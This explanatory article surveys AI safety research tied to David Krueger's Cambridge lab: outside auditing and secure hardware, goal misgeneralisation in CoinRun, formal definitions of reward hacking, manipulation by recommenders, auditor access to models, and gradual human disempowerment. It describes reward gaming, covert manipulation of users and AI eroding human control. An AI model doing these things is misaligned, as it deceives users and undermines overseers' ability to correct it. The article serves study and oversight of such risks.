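David Krueger's part in this report was small. Gretchen Krueger, one of its lead authors, is a different person, who then worked at OpenAI. The published report lists David Krueger 34th, while the web page of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk lists him 52nd and misspells his surname "Kreuger". According to the published report, authors other than the leads do not necessarily endorse all of it.

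Brundage and colleagues recommended ten mechanisms:

| Group | Mechanism | What they asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions | Third-party auditing | A task force to study how to conduct and fund audits |
| | Red teaming | Developers look for weaknesses by attacking their own systems |
| | Bias and safety bounties | Developers pay outsiders who find faults |
| | Incident sharing | Developers tell one another and the public about failures |
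| Software | Audit trails | Standards for keeping records in safety-critical uses |
| | Interpretability | More research that helps people assess risks |
| | Privacy-preserving machine learning | Shared tools for using data without exposing it |
| Hardware | Secure hardware | Security features on AI chips |
| | Precise measurement of computing power | At least one laboratory measures a project in detail |
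| | Computing power for universities | Public funding, so that academics can test companies' claims |

Third-party auditing is meant to let outsiders check a company's claims without making confidential information public. Suppose a company claims that its hiring software treats men and women equally. Publishing the software and the applicants' records would reveal trade secrets and private information. An independent auditor can examine both in confidence, run its own tests and publish a conclusion about the claim. But if the company chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor has a reason to be lenient. The auditor also needs a standard to judge against, and people disagree about what equal treatment means.

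Secure hardware lets someone check which program a distant computer is running. It relies on a secure enclave, a part of the chip that the rest of the machine cannot read or alter:

1. An auditor examines the program and records its fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone edits the program.
2. The enclave loads the program and calculates the fingerprint for itself.
3. The chip signs the result with a secret key that the manufacturer built into it.
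4. The outsider checks the signature and compares the two fingerprints.

A hospital could use this to confirm that a company is processing its scans with the program the auditor approved, and not with one that keeps copies. The check cannot show that the program is safe or fair, so an audit is still needed. It also requires trust in the manufacturer, and researchers have broken into several enclaves. In 2020 ordinary processors offered enclaves but specialised AI chips generally did not. Nvidia has since added them to its AI chips, starting with the H100.

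### Outside auditing in 2026

Outsiders now test AI systems regularly, but much of this testing is not a full audit with access to the company's records. Without those records, testers can see how a finished model behaves, but not whether its developer followed its own safety procedures.

The European Union has gone furthest towards making such scrutiny compulsory. Its voluntary 2025 code of practice calls for independent evaluators to test the riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already known to be safe or no qualified evaluator is available. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act has also allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can restrict a model's access to the European market and fine the provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web explained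 in August 2026.

The Commission has not yet shown how it will use these powers. The AI Act also has an exemption for research and for testing before a model goes on the market, so some of a developer's internal tests may fall outside the Commission's powers.

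## What did the Cambridge lab do with these ideas?

Krueger started his research group at Cambridge in 2021 and had seven PhD students by 2022. In an interview that year, he said "agenda" was too grandiose a word for the group's plans. He had looked for talented people who understood machine learning and cared about the risks, and meant to put them together and "just see what happens". His students largely drove their own research, so the idea for a paper from the lab was not necessarily his.

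Krueger thought that technical research could keep improving alignment but would probably never make advanced AI safe enough to rule out extinction, so people would also have to agree not to build or release some systems. On his University of Cambridge staff page, he listed reward modelling and reward gaming (another name for reward hacking) first among his interests.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) acknowledged funding from the foundation Open Philanthropy and from AI Safety Camp, a programme that brings people together to work on research projects.

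### The coin at the end of the level

Lauro Langosco, who was at Cambridge, and Jack Koch had the idea for that paper independently, and the original team met through AI Safety Camp. Krueger joined after the team had released a first version. He proposed the formal definition and one of the experiments, and wrote much of the version that appeared at a conference in 2022.

The main experiment used CoinRun, a simple platform game. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to avoid enemies and obstacles on its way to a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. The researchers trained the agent on 100,000 different levels, always with the coin at the right-hand end, and then tested it on levels with the coin in a random place. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it had learned to go right, so it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

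This is goal misgeneralisation, in which a system stays competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. The reward was exactly what the designers wanted, so it isn't a specification problem. Langosco and colleagues argued that it could be more dangerous than ordinary incompetence, because a capable agent with the wrong goal can do harm that an incompetent one could not.

More varied training helped. When the researchers placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agent went for the coin much more reliably. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment and found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. Results were less encouraging in a maze experiment that Krueger proposed, where the agent had to find cheese that was always near the top right corner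 during training. As the researchers enlarged that area, the agent got better at finding cheese elsewhere, but it kept relying on location until the area was quite large.

The formal definition is meant to separate a wrong goal from a lack of skill. It compares two explanations of the agent's path, one in which the agent was pursuing some goal and one in which it was following a fixed rule with no goal behind it. In a small grid world, the probability of being goal-directed was 99.99% for paths to the place where the goal used to be and about 7% for paths that wandered at random after an unfamiliar start. Langosco and colleagues acknowledged that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

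The coin and the end of the level correspond respectively to shape and colour in the risk extrapolation experiment. Risk extrapolation is meant to make a network choose the more stable cue, while the work on goal misgeneralisation is about what a capable agent does once it has chosen the wrong one.

Langosco and colleagues cited risk extrapolation as one of the methods that might help, but it could not have helped in the original game. An agent that goes right and an agent that goes for the coin both earn 10 points on every training level they complete, so a penalty on differences between levels does not favor either. The method needs at least a few levels where the two goals earn different scores. A later project was about finding such levels. According to the ERA Fellowship's *Our Fellows*, an intern at KASL worked on choosing training levels by regret, which is the gap between an agent's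 score and the best possible score. An agent that runs past the coin has high regret on any level where the coin is in the middle, so it would get more practice on those levels.

### When is it safe to optimise a stand-in?

An agent can also go wrong because its reward is only a proxy for what people want. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), Skalse, Howe and colleagues asked when improving a proxy can make the true outcome worse. Joar Skalse, at Oxford, and Krueger contributed equally, and their co-authors were at Mila and Cambridge. The paper cites the reward-modelling proposal that Krueger had helped write at DeepMind but, at least in the main text, does not cite his paper on hidden incentives.

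Their definition compares policies, which are rules for choosing actions. Let J be the total reward that a policy earns on average. A proxy and a true reward are *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π)

Switching from π to π′ then raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. If no such pair exists, the two rewards are *unhackable*.

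Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1, but the robot's reward counts only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot always follows a definite plan, this omission is harmless, because no plan earns a higher reward than another while being worse for the owner. A reward that counted only the attic would be hackable, because cleaning the attic alone would score higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner values more.

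The first proxy also becomes hackable once the robot can act at random. Suppose it rolls a die each day, cleans the whole house on a six and otherwise does nothing. On average it earns about 0.33 a day on the proxy and 0.5 on the true reward. A robot that cleans only the kitchen every day earns 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward. Switching from the kitchen to the die therefore raises the proxy reward but halves the true reward.

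The same method works in almost every case. Cleaning only the kitchen earns a third as much true reward as cleaning the whole house, and no proxy reward. A lottery that cleans the whole house with a probability between zero and one third, and otherwise cleans nothing, therefore scores higher than cleaning the kitchen on the proxy but lower on the true reward. Such lotteries are ruled out only if every policy is worth the same fraction of the best result on both measures, in which case the two rewards rank all policies identically.

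This argument assumes that the robot can pick a policy at random once and stick to it. Skalse and colleagues proved that the conclusion also holds for policies that make a new random choice at each step. Over all such policies, two rewards are unhackable only if one of them is constant, meaning that every policy earns the same, or if both rank all policies in the same order. Their abstract mentions only the constant case, but doubling every reward is also safe because it leaves the order unchanged. The problem remains even when the comparison is limited to policies that are close to the best, or to those that are nearly free of randomness.

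A useful proxy is possible in more cases when the list of policies is finite. Skalse and colleagues stated that there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward, provided that the policies differ in what they do. This was slightly wrong, because it fails when there are only two policies and the true reward favours one of them. A proxy must then rank them the same way, the opposite way or equally, which makes it equivalent, hackable or constant. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a corrected version that excludes this case, and proves a similar impossibility result for agents that rely on an imperfect model of the world.

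In the University of Cambridge's *How can AI safety research reduce the risks of AI?* (2023), Krueger said the theorem showed that arbitrarily small errors in a reward could make optimising it unsafe. That is true only in the theorem's strict sense of "unsafe", which ignores the size of the loss. If a proxy misjudges every policy by at most 0.01, switching to a policy with a higher proxy score can reduce true reward by at most 0.02. The definition also counts policies that training would never find. Skalse and colleagues pointed out that a dishwashing robot that solved climate change would do badly on its proxy and very well by human values, but nobody expects a robot to find that policy while learning to wash dishes.

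They called their definition "arguably too strict" and said that reward hacking had usually been avoidable in practice. Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a looser one in 2024. It applies only to proxies that correlate with the true reward, and such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it does worse than some reference policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses that definition to prove that its corrected rewards are not hackable.

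Even so, Skalse and colleagues warned that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable. They concluded that developers should use these rewards to train a system in a controlled setting and then check the system itself before releasing it.

### Agents and manipulation

Two papers from 2023 are more closely tied to the work on hidden incentives. In one, *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023) warned about systems that act with less and less human direction. Alan Chan of Mila was the first of the paper's 22 authors, and its direction came mostly from him, Krueger and Tegan Maharaj, who had co-written the hidden-incentives paper.

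They described four characteristics that make a system more agentic:

- *Underspecification*: people give it a goal without saying how to achieve it.
- *Directness of impact*: it acts on the world without a person in between.
- *Goal-directedness*: it behaves as if it had a measurable objective.
- *Long-term planning*: its decisions depend on one another over a long period.

Someone writing a literature review with a search engine chooses the queries, reads the papers and compiles the results. A more agentic system can do all of this when given only the topic. Chan and colleagues did not count a factory robot as an agent, even though it may work for weeks without an operator, because it only does what its makers intended.

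They expected some harms to build up slowly from decisions that each seem minor, and cited evidence that a single rent-setting algorithm had pushed up housing costs across the United States. They also warned that power could shift from people to machines as separate groups each hand over a little more, or concentrate in the few companies able to build the largest systems. They proposed, among other things, that governments ban systems above a certain level of agency from sectors such as finance, energy and the military.

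Chan and colleagues cited the hidden-incentives paper for its example of a simple predictive program that changes its users' interests instead of predicting them better. They also cited it for the claim that recommenders trained to look far ahead have an incentive to manipulate people. This leaves out the more surprising result of the 2020 experiments, that nominally short-sighted learners could exploit such incentives too.

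*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* makes fuller use of the earlier paper. Chan and Micah Carroll, of the University of California, Berkeley, led it jointly. With Krueger and Hal Ashton, they broke manipulation down into four questions: whether influencing people would improve the system's score, whether the system acts as though it were planning that influence, whether people are unaware of it, and whether it harms them. Lack of awareness distinguishes manipulation from persuasion, where people know about the influence and accept it, and from coercion, where they know about it but do not accept it.

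Harm is the hardest of these to measure, because it requires a comparison with how people would have changed without the system. For a social media feed, the alternative could be posts in date order, posts chosen at random or no feed at all, and each would give a different answer.

Carroll and his co-authors cited the hidden-incentives paper repeatedly and took from it the idea of hiding an incentive from a system instead of removing it. They also applied its argument about outer layers of training to real companies. A recommender may learn only to get the next click, but if its developers keep retraining and adjusting it, and retain whichever version makes the most money, that process could favour long-term manipulation. In his 2023 interview with the University of Cambridge, Krueger used the simulated recommender from the earlier work to explain the problem.

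They disagreed with the earlier paper on one point. They read it as treating all intentional influence as manipulation, and objected that a program that chooses mathematics exercises for students would then count as manipulative. Such a program is useful only because it changes what students know.

### What an auditor needs to see

Krueger told the university in the same interview that AI developers mostly "mark their own homework". The 2020 report on checkable claims had recommended outside audits, but left open how much auditors should be able to see. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) took up that question. Stephen Casper and Carson Ezell led the paper, and Krueger was one of more than 20 authors. Both works are concerned with outside audits, but that is not evidence that Krueger initiated the 2024 project.

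With black-box access, an auditor can only send a model inputs and read its outputs. Casper and colleagues argued that auditors need two more kinds of access. White-box access lets them examine the model's internal calculations and modify it. Outside-the-box access gives them information about how the developer built and tested the model, such as training data, documentation and internal results.

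Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot will ever explain how to make a weapon. With black-box access, the auditor tries many prompts and may miss the one that works. White-box access lets the auditor calculate which changes to a prompt make a dangerous answer more likely, and search in that direction. The auditor can also train the model a little further to see whether its refusals disappear, as they might if someone stole the model and did the same. The developer's records would show whether the training data contained instructions for making weapons.

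This much access could expose trade secrets or the model itself, so Casper and colleagues also discussed technical, physical and legal safeguards, such as having auditors work on the developer's premises. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues for black-box access as the minimum, because it carries fewer risks, works for any kind of model and shows how the system actually behaves. The two positions are compatible, since a minimum need not be enough. Finding a harmful answer in a black-box test is good evidence of a problem, but failing to find one is much weaker evidence of safety.

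Usman Anwar, a PhD student in the lab, led *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey with Krueger as senior author. It sets out 18 problems and more than 200 research questions, which makes it the closest the group came to publishing a research agenda.

### Losing control without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment*, a paper led by Jan Kulveit and Raymond Douglas, returned to the idea of an economy that no longer needs people. It came out in January 2025, after Krueger had left Cambridge, and gives his affiliation as Mila. It cites ARCHES only briefly, for its advice to consider the side effects of many AI systems interacting.

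"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they depend on human participation. Wages make up about 60% of the American economy, and consumer spending about 70%. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and ideas need people to spread them. If AI replaces people in these roles, the paper argues, institutions can drift away from human interests without anyone planning a takeover, because companies and governments that keep people in charge will lose out to those that do not.

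This fills a gap in the displacement scenario in ARCHES, which did not explain why people would fail to use their votes, shares and taxes to protect themselves. Kulveit and colleagues argued that these protections depend on the same conditions. States that live on oil revenue instead of taxes tend to be less answerable to their citizens, and a state that lived on taxes from AI companies might become less answerable too. Redistributing the profits would keep people fed but make them dependent on a government that no longer needed them. To show that owning shares might not protect people either, they cited the English landed aristocracy, which lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite its great wealth.

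"Gradual Disempowerment" proposed measuring AI's share of the economy, requiring human oversight of important decisions and taxing AI revenue, but said that nobody had a concrete, plausible plan for stopping humans from gradually losing influence to AI. If only one country limited AI, it might fall behind the others.

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Petr Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objected that people would resist this. He argued that Kulveit and colleagues described only feedback that makes matters worse, and neglected the strikes, political movements and regulation that could slow or reverse the trend. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to win rules on the use of AI. Jedlička expected skilled professionals to be better able to organise than earlier workers who lost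 their jobs to machines. He also expected different outcomes in Europe, China and the United States, because their institutions differ, and thought that fear of advanced AI might cause upheaval before the technology arrived.

The criticism is fair when applied to the prediction of a smooth decline. It is weaker against the argument about competition, because resistance would have to succeed in enough countries to change the outcome. Jedlička himself noted that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. Kulveit and colleagues had also considered revolt, and feared that governments with AI-run police and surveillance could prevent it. Strikes work while employers still need the strikers, so people have the most power to resist before AI has replaced them.

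### Back in Montreal

While at Cambridge, Krueger was also a research director at the British government's Frontier AI Taskforce (later the AI Security Institute), where he worked on methods for evaluating AI systems. He is now an assistant professor at the University of Montreal and a member of Mila. CIFAR describes his current work as combining technical research, education, outreach, governance and advocacy. In 2025 he founded Evitable, a nonprofit that aims to inform the public about the risks of AI.
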